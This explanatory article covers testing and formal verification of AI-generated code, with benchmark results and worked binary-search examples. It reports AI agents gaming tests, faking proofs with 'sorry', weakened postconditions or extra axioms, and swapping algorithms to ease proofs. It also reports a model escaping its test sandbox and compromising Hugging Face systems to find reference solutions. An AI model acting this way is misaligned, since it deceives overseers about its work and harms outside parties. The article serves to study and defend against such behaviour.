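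Another Jitskit program is harder to judge, because the code alone doesn't show whether its shortcut is a hack or a legitimate optimisation. On a recorded workload whose keys were closely packed integers, the agent left out the hash function, which normally turns a key into a storage position, and used the key itself as the position. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, different keys would collide and the store would silently return wrong data. Liu and colleagues treat the shortcut as a hack, but they add that it becomes legitimate if the real keys will always be closely packed integers and the specification says so.

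Security patches go wrong in a similar way. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 repair six serious vulnerabilities. Few patches closed every route of attack without changing the program's behaviour. The models often added a fragile check that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause.

An agent can do this without intending to deceive, because it can revise a program hundreds of times against the same suite, and each failed test or speed measurement gives it more information about what scores well. Krentsel and colleagues think human developers are less prone to the problem, because they fill gaps in the requirements with common sense about what a database is for.

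Cheating may also spread between agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of AI agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

The result was different in a code repository. Mawer planted a test hack, marked as approved, and ran Anthropic's agent Claude Code on the repository 200 times. No run copied the hack. By the rule of three, that puts the copying rate below 1.5% for this one hack in this one repository. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through a team's rules for accepting work and not through its existing code. None of the 200 runs removed the hack either, so a compromised test may stay in a suite for a long time and always count as a pass.

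### Tests from an independent author

The most obvious remedy is to have someone other than the code's author write the tests. For models, this can simply mean starting a fresh session to write them, which nearly doubled the share of faults caught in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues.

Jitskit adds an auditor, an agent that inspects the code every few rounds for signs of reward hacking and writes tests to catch what it finds. With the auditor, the system produced stores for 18 specifications, all of which passed the enlarged test suites. Claude Code on its own either cheated or produced slower programs. The comparison doesn't show how much the auditor contributed, because Jitskit differs from plain Claude Code in several other ways.

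Independent testers cannot detect an omission that they share with the developer. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of an empty list or an integer overflow. If neither the developer nor the model thinks of it, the test passes and the program stays broken. Krentsel and colleagues extend the point to teams of AI reviewers. If they all work from the same requirements and test environment, adding reviewers means the code is inspected more closely, but it provides no new evidence that the requirements are right. A second tester who had Jitskit's specification and the same benchmark data could easily have written the same check that bytes written must equal bytes read. The human reviewer caught the trick because a sudden sixfold gain looked implausible, although no requirement mentioned implausible gains.

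Independent tests can also reject correct code, like the SWE-bench tests that rejected valid fixes. When a test fails, someone has to find out whether the program or the test is wrong. An agent told to make every test pass may instead change correct code to satisfy a faulty test.

### Held-out tests

A coding agent is less able to fit its code to tests it never sees. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) therefore recommends keeping some cases out of the agent's development loop. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* describes a study from October 2026 in which AI systems made 50 attempts at building agents for 25 tasks. The agents that scored above 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Fitting to the examples was only one cause of the low scores, because some of the agents failed to run at all.

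The final score on hidden tests stops measuring performance on unseen cases if a team reports each failure to the agent and asks for a repair, because the agent gradually learns what the tests contain. The test files also have to be out of the agent's reach. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of its test environment, reached the internet, and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while searching for the benchmark's reference solutions.

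A hidden test cannot detect a shortcut that also works on the hidden cases. If the Berkeley team had held back a thousand reads from the same benchmark, the seed-storing program would have passed every one, because the hidden values would have been just as predictable as the visible ones. Liu and colleagues recommend storing values that include randomness the program cannot reconstruct, restarting the store to check that the data survive, and shuffling the keys with a secret seed on every run.

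### Property-based testing

Property-based testing eases the oracle problem, because one general rule can check the outputs for thousands of generated inputs. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original, whatever the file contains. Thinking of good rules has always been the hard part, and language models can now propose them.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) tried this on 100 Python packages. Its agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties that the documentation or the code's callers supported, then wrote and ran tests. When a test failed, the agent assessed whether the code or the test was at fault, and reported only failures it judged to be real bugs. It produced 984 reports on 933 modules for about $5,500.

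Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports. They judged 56% of them valid, with a 95% interval from 42% to 70%, and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The sample excluded the fifth of the reports that the model had scored lowest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 was probably lower. Of the 21 reports that got full marks under a stricter scoring scheme, 18 were valid. Claude assigned these scores too, so a model can do a good part of the sorting.

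One real bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. A function for drawing random samples from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding errors. The maintainers accepted a patch. Another bug was in a cloud-computing package, where a function that should split a dictionary into successive chunks returned the first chunk every time.

The false alarms came partly from unclear intentions. The agent tested that a function for computing the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar, but agreed that it was confusing. The two reviewers also often disagreed before they discussed their verdicts, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well raise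 fewer false alarms, but they cannot read an intention the developers never recorded.

A property test cannot detect a fault that its property permits. Anthropic's example of a property test checks that no element of a sorting function's result is larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, so the tester also has to check that the result contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

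The test-input generator matters as much as the property being tested. Jitskit already checked a good general rule, that a read returns the last value written. The seed-storing program would have failed that check almost at once if the test data had been arbitrary random bytes.

### Differential testing

If a trusted program already does the same job, the tester can use differential testing, which means running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This suits rewrites and optimisations best, because the old program reflects years of undocumented decisions about odd cases. For binary search, the reference would be the slow loop that checks every element, since such a simple program is unlikely to contain a mistake.

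The comparison has to allow for differences that the contract permits. When searching for 4 in the array 4, 4, 4, the loop finds the first 4 and binary search finds the middle one, and both meet the contract. Requiring identical positions would reject a correct program, so the test should check only that the two programs agree on whether the key is present and that any position they return holds the key.

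Differential testing cannot detect a fault that the new program shares with the reference program. Shafique and colleagues' AI-written `grep` and the human-written original both hung on the same search patterns because they relied on the same library, so a comparison would have shown no difference. The reference may also contain old bugs that the new program must reproduce to pass. And the tests show agreement only on the inputs tried. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, no test puts a 4-megabyte value in a data store, so the old and new versions could treat such values differently without anyone knowing.

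Comparison with a reference would not have exposed the seed-storing database on its original benchmark either, because a database that stored the actual data would have returned exactly the same bytes for the same requests.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing evaluates the test suite rather than the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` turned into `<=`. The tool runs the suite on each mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. If a mutant passes every test, either the suite lacks a test that would catch the change or the change didn't affect the program's behavior.

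A test suite for the binary search program might have just two tests, both on the sorted array 2, 5, 7, 11, 13. A search for 11 should return 3, and a search for 7 should return 2. The table shows how five mutants of the program do on these tests and on a third, in which a search for 12 should return −1 because 12 is not in the array.

| Change to the program | Search for 11 | Search for 7 | Search for 12 |
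|---|---|---|---|
| `lo < hi` becomes `lo <= hi` | passes | passes | never finishes |
| `lo := mid + 1` becomes `lo := mid` | passes | passes | never finishes |
| `hi := mid` becomes `hi := mid - 1` | returns −1 | passes | passes |
| `return -1` becomes `return 0` | passes | passes | returns 0 |
| `lo < hi` becomes `lo != hi` | passes | passes | passes |

The two original tests catch one of the five mutants, a score of 20%. The search for 7 catches none, because the program finds 7 at its first look and never reaches the changed code. Adding the search for 12 raises the score to 80%, because none of the earlier tests looked for a missing key.

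No test can catch the last mutant, because `lo` never exceeds `hi` in this program, so "less than" and "not equal to" always give the same result. The best possible score is therefore 80%. By Rice's theorem, no tool can recognise every such harmless change, so a person or a model has to review the surviving mutants. If a team demands 100% from an agent, the agent may write tests that check irrelevant details of the code to raise the score.

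A high mutation score shows that the suite detects small changes to the existing code. It doesn't show that the expected answers are right, because a suite built on a misreading of the task will reject mutants of a program with the same misreading just as reliably. It also doesn't support a bound on the failure probability, because that bound depends on how many inputs the tester drew and from where. Finally, mutation testing cannot reveal missing code. Almost any change to the number generator in the seed-storing database would produce wrong bytes and fail the suite, so the database could get a high mutation score without storing any values.

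## How to obtain a machine-checked proof of generated code

No model could have proved that the seed-storing database always returns the last value written, because that claim covers every value a user might store, including values that no seed can regenerate. Requiring a proof therefore rules out such programs, but someone has to find the proof. Language models can now find proofs for small programs with little effort, and the main difficulties are in the surrounding procedure and in larger programs.

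### From contract to accepted proof

The first step is to choose a language that has a verifier, a tool that checks programs against specifications. Dafny has one built in, and Verus adds contracts and proofs to Rust. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, a different kind of tool. A team with existing Rust code can also use a translator such as Aeneas to turn it into Lean functions, then prove properties of those functions.

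Next, somebody writes the contract and locks it. The model then writes the program and whatever else the verifier needs to confirm that the program meets the contract. The verifier accepts the result or returns error messages, and the model revises the result until the verifier accepts it or the budget runs out. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models five rounds on most tasks. Newer agents can usually run the verifier on scratch copies any number of times before submitting.

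The lock matters because a model can get a verifier's approval without proving anything. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof, with only a warning. A model could also weaken the postcondition, or add an axiom that assumes the result. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a system that writes databases with Rocq proofs. Without a final audit, only 7 of 21 runs ended in a genuine proof. Nine left gaps or extra axioms, and five proved vacuous statements. With the audit, 20 runs ended in a genuine proof and one did not finish. The audit is an ordinary script, so a model's arguments cannot change its result.

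A signer can copy the acceptance rule that Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. The agent may fill in only the proof, and the theorem must match the original byte for byte. Lean must report no axioms beyond its three standard ones, and every accepted proof must pass again in a clean copy of the project.

### Binary search, proved in full

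The binary search program already has its contract, but Dafny cannot verify it yet. A loop may run any number of times, and the verifier cannot follow every possible run. It needs loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the first pass and that every pass preserves. Three invariants are enough here, and they go directly under the `while` line:

```
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
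    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < key
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> key < a[i]
    decreases hi - lo
```

The first invariant is that `lo` and `hi` are in order and inside the array. The second is that every element before `lo` is smaller than the key, and the third is that every element from `hi` onwards is larger. If the key is in the array, it must be at or after `lo` and before `hi`.

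Before the first pass, `lo` is 0 and `hi` is the length of the array, so the first invariant holds. The other two hold because there are no elements before position 0 or after the end.

During a pass, `lo` is less than `hi`, and `mid` is half of `lo + hi`, rounded down. That sum is at least twice `lo` and less than twice `hi`, so `lo <= mid < hi`. The program can therefore read `a[mid]` safely. It then does one of three things:

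- If `a[mid]` is smaller than the key, `lo` becomes `mid + 1`. The array is sorted, so every element up to and including position `mid` is also smaller than the key, and the second invariant still holds. The first holds because `mid < hi` means that `mid + 1 <= hi`. The third doesn't mention `lo`.
- If `a[mid]` is larger than the key, `hi` becomes `mid`. Every element from `mid` onwards is also larger than the key, so the third invariant still holds. The first holds because `lo <= mid`, and the second doesn't mention `hi`.
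- Otherwise `a[mid]` equals the key and the method returns `mid`. This is a valid position that holds the key, as the first `ensures` line requires. The second `ensures` line applies only to negative results.

The `decreases` line gives the quantity used to prove termination. The first case raises `lo` and the second lowers `hi`, so `hi - lo` shrinks on every pass. It is a whole number and the first invariant keeps it from going below zero, so the loop must end.

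If the loop ends without finding the key, `lo < hi` is false. Since `lo <= hi` holds, `lo` equals `hi`. Every position is now either before `lo`, where the elements are too small, or from `hi` onwards, where they are too large. No element equals the key, so the method may return −1, and the proof is complete.

Dafny does nearly all of this reasoning automatically. The author supplies the invariants, and Dafny can usually infer a `decreases` line as simple as this one. Finding invariants is the creative part, and until recently people had to do it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, May 2026) reported that AI provers handled bounds and case distinctions well in the paper's cryptographic code, but that loop invariants remained manual work. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues were using Claude Opus 5.5 to find them. For a function that reverses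 the digits of a number, the model wrote an invariant stating that finishing the reversal from the current state would give the expected answer, and it completed the proof in about two minutes.

One step in the binary search proof depends on how the verifier models integers. The proof that `lo <= mid < hi` relies on `lo + hi` being exact, which it is with Dafny's unlimited integers. With 32-bit integers and an array of more than about a billion elements, the sum can overflow and become negative. Amrollahi and colleagues recall that Java's standard library contained this bug for nearly a decade. Verus and Aeneas model fixed-width integers, so they would require a proof that the sum fits. No such proof exists for arrays of that size, but the programmer can write `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` instead, which never exceeds `hi`.

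### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus turn the program, its contract and its invariants into logical formulas that, if true, guarantee that the program meets the contract. For binary search, one such formula is that if the invariants hold and `a[mid]` is smaller than the key, the invariants still hold after `lo` becomes `mid + 1`. An SMT solver, which searches for proofs automatically, then tries to prove each formula. Nobody has to write out the proof steps if the solver succeeds, but if it runs out of time, the author may learn very little about why.

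In Lean or Rocq, the author writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics, each of which simplifies what is left to prove. When a tactic fails, the system shows the proof state: the known facts and the remaining goals. The proof takes more writing, but anyone can recheck the resulting file with the kernel. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that a pass from Verus is only a solver's result, which nobody can check outside Verus.

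Early results were much better in the solver-based languages, Dafny and Verus, than in Lean. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Models had to write both the program and the proof. At least one of nine models solved 82% of the tasks tested in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. These figures slightly overstate success, because about 9% of the solved specifications that the team inspected were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

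The tasks also differed between languages, which makes the results harder to compare. *AlgoVeri*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, uses the same contracts for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. The order stayed the same, with success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

Fang and Xiong (2026) found the opposite in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*. They gave an agent 30 minutes to build a verified program, once with Rocq and once with Dafny. The Rocq run finished, but in the Dafny run the solver kept timing out, and the agent tried one reformulation after another without learning what was wrong. They conclude that proof assistants suit agents better because a proof state shows the agent what to fix. That is plausible but rests on one run with each tool.

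With the strongest models of late 2026, the choice of language affects success much less. Serbanuta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt the 50 problems in their benchmark with the longest known Verus proofs. It proved 49 in Verus. Of these problems, 47 also had Lean versions, and it proved all of those in Lean. A signer can therefore choose a language for other reasons, such as whether a customer wants to recheck the proof or whether the developers can read the code.

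### Which properties cost more to prove

A proof can cover much less than full correctness, and a weaker property often takes less work to prove. The table lists five common kinds of property, roughly from least work to most.

| Property | What the proof must show | For binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program touches only memory that belongs to it | `mid` is a position in the array |
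| No crash | No operation fails, for example by dividing by zero | `lo + hi` must also fit in the machine's integers |
| Termination | The program always finishes | `hi - lo` keeps shrinking |
| Functional correctness | The output is the right one | All three invariants hold |
| Secrecy | An observer learns nothing about secret inputs | False if the key is secret |

Memory safety often needs no separate proof. In safe Rust, the compiler rules out most memory errors and inserts checks for the rest, so an out-of-range array index stops the program before it can read memory outside the array. The proof then only has to show that the program never stops in this way. C has no such checks, so a C program needs a separate proof of memory safety.

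The difficulty of proving termination varies by program. For binary search, it took one line naming a quantity that shrinks at each step. A program that waits for a reply over a network has no such quantity unless the proof assumes that the reply will arrive.

Proof success rates also vary within functional correctness. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) had a model write many different statements about Rust solutions to programming puzzles, then tried to prove them in Lean. Their prover proved 84% of the statements about edge cases, such as an empty input, but only 31% of the explicit contracts.

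Secrecy is usually the hardest property to prove because it concerns pairs of runs. The proof must show that if two runs differ only in the secret, an observer cannot tell them apart. Binary search fails this test when the search key is secret. In the array 2, 5, 7, 11, 13, a search for 7 takes one look and a search for 11 takes three, so anyone who can time the program learns something about the key. The program is still functionally correct, because its contract doesn't cover timing. Timing also depends on the compiler and the processor, which most proofs about program text leave out.

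### How quickly the success rates have risen

The 2025 rates are far out of date for short programs. VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark, contains about a thousand contest problems with Rust solutions and Verus specifications. At its release, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote an accepted proof on its first attempt for 14% of them. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

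The newer model accounts for only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no feedback, while Opus 5.5 could run Lean freely and submit up to 40 times. In the separate Verus experiment, where Opus 5.5 had error messages but no other tools, it proved 18 of the 50 problems on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Memorization probably contributed little to the Lean result, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, although the public Verus proofs could have supplied hints.

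Smaller models can also do much of this work. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in a sample for about 40 cents each. An Ada programmer translated 26 of the vericoding tasks into SPARK, a verifiable form of Ada, and reports in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* that a 30-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer solved 25 of them.

These are short programs with ready-made specifications, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well the results will carry over to customers' code. Good provers still fail on many harder statements about short programs. Ganguly and colleagues gave their system, built on Claude Fable 5, up to 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements in their puzzle collection, and it proved 52.7%. The Rust code uses fixed-width integers and nested loops, so a proof has to show that no overflow or failed array access can occur, and that the answer is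 right.

### Larger programs, and the cost of seL4

In a larger program, a proof about one function depends on facts about others, and changing one function can break proofs elsewhere. In August 2026, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues) tested how AI agents handle this, using 43 code collections taken from real projects. Each agent had 90 minutes to write the missing functions and prove every specification. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, completed 27 collections. It proved 87% of the specifications, but the ones it missed tended to depend on the same few invariants, which it hadn't found. The successful runs built shared libraries of lemmas, smaller results that several proofs can use.

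Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by changing the program. Ye and colleagues found that in five runs an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. The same substitution is possible with binary search, because a loop that checks every element in turn satisfies the same contract and is easier to prove correct. A team that cares about speed therefore has to measure it separately or specify the algorithm in advance.

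In Fang and Xiong's Rocq run, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 produced a complete working interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a widely used processor design. The interpreter reads a program written for a RISC-V processor and imitates what the processor would do. The agent started from the official descriptions of the instructions and worked without human help. Within 30 minutes it had written 821 lines of functions, 116 lines of type definitions and 922 lines of properties and proofs. A tool then converted the functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unverified lines for input and output.

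The jump instruction JALR shows what kind of property the agent proved. JALR jumps to a computed address and saves the return address. The agent planned proofs that the saved and new addresses are correct, that the last bit of the new address is always zero, and that nothing else changes, since an instruction could jump correctly and still corrupt an unrelated register. The finished interpreter passed 265 generated tests and ran 98 million fuzzing inputs without a crash. However, no person reviewed the properties, and the guarantee also depends on the tool that produced the C++.

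Thirty minutes is far less than the 20 person-years that Kleppmann cites for seL4, a project that verified about 435 lines of code per person-year. The seL4 proof has 23 lines for every line of code, whereas the interpreter has about one line of properties and proof per line of functions. Part of the difference comes from the task, because seL4 is written in C, with pointers and shared memory, and its proof shows that the whole kernel follows an abstract description of its behaviour. The interpreter consists of pure functions, which take one state and return another, and most of its properties concern a single instruction.

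Distributed databases allow a fairer comparison. Human experts spent 9 to 12 months verifying a key-value store that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Agarwal and colleagues gave their system that store's specification and six new ones of the same kind. It produced a verified program for each of the seven, in an average of 6.9 hours and at an average cost of $106. Ordinary coding agents with the same budget produced verified programs for two. Their system checks each partial proof as it writes the code, so it can abandon a bad design early. An expert took a few days to write the six new specifications, so most of the remaining human work was in the specifications.

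### The five-outcome study and the case for proof-based benchmarks

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as passing tests. Their main evidence is the experiment in which models tried to prove their own test-passing Lean programs correct or wrong. It used two benchmarks, Verina, with 189 tasks, and VeriBench, with 153, and put every program into one of five groups:

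| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Passed, then proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Passed, then proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, no proof either way | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |

Of the 382 programs that passed their tests, 316 were proved neither correct nor incorrect. The experiment found no faulty program that the tests had accepted, so the 316 unproved programs do not show that the tests missed bugs. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the 316 are probably correct, and they confirmed this for every case they inspected. They argue that code without verified reasoning gives its user no machine-checked reason to trust it, which is true but would be equally true if the tests had caught every bug.

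The size of the gap also depended on the prover. Before the study, Shanker (2025) had announced in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* that a system from the company Harmonic could prove 160 of Verina's 189 reference programs correct and 23 wrong. Checking a reference program is slightly different from writing a new one, but in May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues' system wrote new programs for 176 of the 189 tasks and proved them correct. By October, Ganguly and colleagues had proved each of the 189 reference programs either correct or wrong.

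The row of zeros also doesn't show that the programs were all correct, because the search for counterexamples may have been too weak. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that models proved 12 of Verina's specifications, in a translated version, impossible to satisfy. Any program written for an impossible specification is wrong, so a strong search should find a counterexample. The translation may have made some of these specifications impossible, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about treating the zeros as evidence of correctness.

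Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a short Lean specification for each of the six SWE-bench bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. Each specification rejects the faulty code and accepts the repaired version.

| Program | The fault | Rule in the specification | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy, equation classifier | Treated mixed powers as equal powers | All exponents must match | *x*⁴ + *y*² = *c* |
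| SymPy, derangements (reorderings that move every element) | Compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original | No element stays in place | The list 1, 0 returned unchanged |
| scikit-learn, logistic regression | Copied a starting row where it should have reversed the sign | The two rows are opposites | A starting value of 1 |
| scikit-learn, Lasso regression | Turned a one-element list into a plain number | The result is always a list | Data with one feature |
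| Astropy, file detection | Ignored a wrong file extension and checked something else | The extension alone decides when only a path is given | A wrong extension with an astronomy object attached |
| Astropy, masked data | Tested the wrong variable for a missing mask | Every combination of masks gives a result | One mask present, one missing |

The examples show that short specifications, with a median of 28 lines of Lean, can express realistic bugs. They don't show that anyone would have written these specifications before the bugs were known, because the team wrote each one from the bug report and aimed it at the rule that the faulty code broke. For instance, a function that rejects every candidate would satisfy the derangement rule. A single test on the list 1, 0 would have caught the same bug. The six examples also came from about twenty attempts, some of which the team left out because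 they relied on assumptions that didn't fit the rest of the project. The proofs concern small Lean models of the Python code, not the code itself.

The argument for proof-based benchmarks doesn't depend entirely on these results. A test benchmark that every model passes can't be used to rank models or guide their training, whereas proofs remain difficult. Amrollahi and colleagues also worry that models trained only to pass tests will learn to write code that looks right. Critics reply that models can game proofs too, by proving that code meets a meaningless specification. Supporters answer that the checker is fixed, so reviewers can concentrate on one written specification, which is easier to dispute than an intention that they must infer from a list of examples. Another objection is that specifications take work to write. A benchmark can reuse each specification for every model it tests,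 but a company proving its own program correct can't spread the work in this way.

Later results have weakened the claim that proofs will keep measuring progress after tests no longer do. Models have now solved nearly everything in Verina, AlgoVeri and VeriContest, so these benchmarks no longer separate the best systems either. Amrollahi and colleagues had expected stronger provers to close the gap on easy tasks and larger programs to reopen it, and the results on Vero fit that expectation. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* accordingly calls for three things that a proof requirement alone does not provide: realistic engineering tasks, problems that models cannot have seen in training, and scores that show where an attempt failed.

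### What a failed proof attempt shows

A verifier's rejection means only that the verifier did not receive a valid proof. Deleting the third invariant from the binary search program causes Dafny to report that it cannot prove the postcondition, although the code that runs is unchanged and still correct. Changing `hi := mid` to `hi := mid - 1` introduces a real bug, and Dafny reports that it cannot prove an invariant. In both cases, a programmer cannot tell from the message alone whether the code or the proof is at fault.

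A provable theorem can also seem out of reach when the model stops early. Serbanuta and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 5.5 on ten theorems that were expensive to prove. At its lowest effort setting, the model gave up on each one within about two minutes, but it proved all ten at its two highest settings.

The signer should be more suspicious of a failed proof attempt if the prover usually succeeds on correct programs. For example, if 5% of a model's test-passing programs are wrong and the prover succeeds on only 20% of the correct ones, roughly the rate for Opus 4.6 on Verina, a failure raises the chance that a program is wrong from 5% to about 6%. If the prover succeeds on 99% of the correct ones, a failure raises it to 84%. A failed proof attempt has therefore become a much stronger warning for short programs, but only where the prover's success rate on similar code is known.

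The signer can ask for a refutation as well as a proof. A refutation gives an input that meets the precondition but leads to a wrong output, and the checker can confirm it as reliably as a proof. On 600 proof tasks from real verification projects, Ganguly and colleagues' system proved 588, refuted 9 and left 3 undecided. Starting with property-based testing against the postcondition often takes less work, since one failure ends the search. If the team finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it can simplify the code and try again, prove a weaker property such as the absence of crashes, or promise only what its tests support.

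## Turning fuzz tests into proofs in 123 open-source libraries

Few open-source projects have a formal specification, but many have fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on widely used libraries and reports crashes to the maintainers. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published a study that reused these tests as specifications. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. This allows a comparison of fuzzing and proof on the same entry points, the places where a test calls into a library.

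### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A fuzzer generates inputs as strings of bytes, and a short function called a harness uses each string to call the library. A harness for a C version of binary search could look like this:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  if (size < 1) return 0;
  const uint8_t *a = data + 1;
  int n = (int)(size - 1);
  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
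    if (a[i-1] > a[i]) return 0;
  int r = binary_search(a, n, data[0]);
  assert(r < n);
  assert(r < 0 || a[r] == data[0]);
  return 0;
}
```

The first byte is the key and the rest are the array. The harness skips unsorted arrays, because the contract doesn't cover them. The two `assert` lines crash the program if the search returns a position outside the array or one that doesn't hold the key.

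Purely random inputs would seldom reach the search, since ten random bytes are in order only about once in three million tries. Real fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and make small changes to them. But the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the study's system, OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a theorem. A compiler combines the harness and the library into a single program for a RISC-V processor. It also inserts sanitizers, which are checks that crash the program if it touches memory it shouldn't or does something the C language leaves undefined. Without them, a program that read a few bytes past the end of an array might simply carry on, and a proof that it never crashes would reveal little about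 memory safety. The system then combines the program with formal descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates a theorem of this form:

> For every input under 64 MB and every response from the modelled operating system, the program exits normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion.

Nobody writes this theorem statement by hand. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. The theorem requires the program to exit, so it also rules out endless loops like the one in the AI-written `dash`. It doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes ten minutes on a small file can still satisfy it.

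When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the system generates a new theorem for the patched program. Claude could easily cheat by making the library reject every input, since such a library never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of all changes.

How much the theorem covers depends on the assertions in the harness. The binary search harness doesn't check that the key is absent when the search returns −1, so a search that always returns −1 would pass. A few more lines could check every element after a negative result, and the no-crash theorem would then cover the whole contract for arrays of bytes. Some real harnesses contain checks like this. A common one compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, so a proof that the harness never crashes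 also proves that compression loses no data.

A correct proof could also miss bugs that appear only above the size limit. The overflow bug in binary search needs an array of more than about a billion elements, and an input under 64 MB can supply only about 64 million one-byte elements. The researchers can raise the limit, but they then have to generate the theorem again and repeat the proof.

### 180 million lines of proof

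The study produced accepted proofs for 239 entry points, totaling 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The Russian technology news site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, reports that a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the amount that Claude wrote at a billion lines, which presumably includes drafts and failed attempts.

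Even a small piece of code can need a very long proof. The 391 lines of C in cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data, reportedly needed some 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4.

Much of the difference comes from proving facts about machine code instead of source code. The compiled program contains the start-up code, the memory allocator, the parts of the C library that cJSON uses, and the sanitizers' checks. If cJSON's program is the size OpenNET describes, it has about 46 instructions for each of the 391 lines, and many of those instructions have nothing to do with JSON. The proof still has to cover them, because a mistake in the memory allocator could also crash the program.

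Machine code also lacks the structure that makes source-level proofs short. In Dafny, assigning to `lo` cannot change `hi`, so the proof doesn't have to show this. A machine instruction writes to a numbered memory address, so the proof must show that the address is the intended one and that the write doesn't change anything else the program needs.

JSON adds a difficulty because its lists can contain other lists. cJSON's parser calls itself for each level of nesting, and each call uses some of the program's stack memory. An input of ten million opening brackets could exhaust the stack, so by default cJSON rejects anything nested more than 1,000 levels deep. A proof must show that every call respects that limit and that 1,000 levels fit on the stack. It must also cover failed memory requests, which can happen at many points in the parser.

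The resulting theorem is still weak. cJSON's public fuzz harness reads four option bytes, parses the rest of the input, prints the parsed data back as text, and discards the text without comparing it with the input. A version of cJSON that turned every number into zero would therefore satisfy the theorem, provided it didn't crash.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Lim and colleagues report that the proof attempts uncovered hundreds of bugs in libraries that fuzzers had been testing for years. According to OpenNET, the bugs included logic errors and buffer overflows. One overflow was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and is now listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities.

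Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and one reportedly needs about 20 MB. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that large because they work best with short ones, which run quickly and are more likely to trigger different code after a small change. A size calculation that goes wrong only after millions of items can therefore survive years of fuzzing. A proof has to establish, without running any inputs, that the calculation is right for every length up to the limit, so the attempt fails if the calculation is wrong for any of them.

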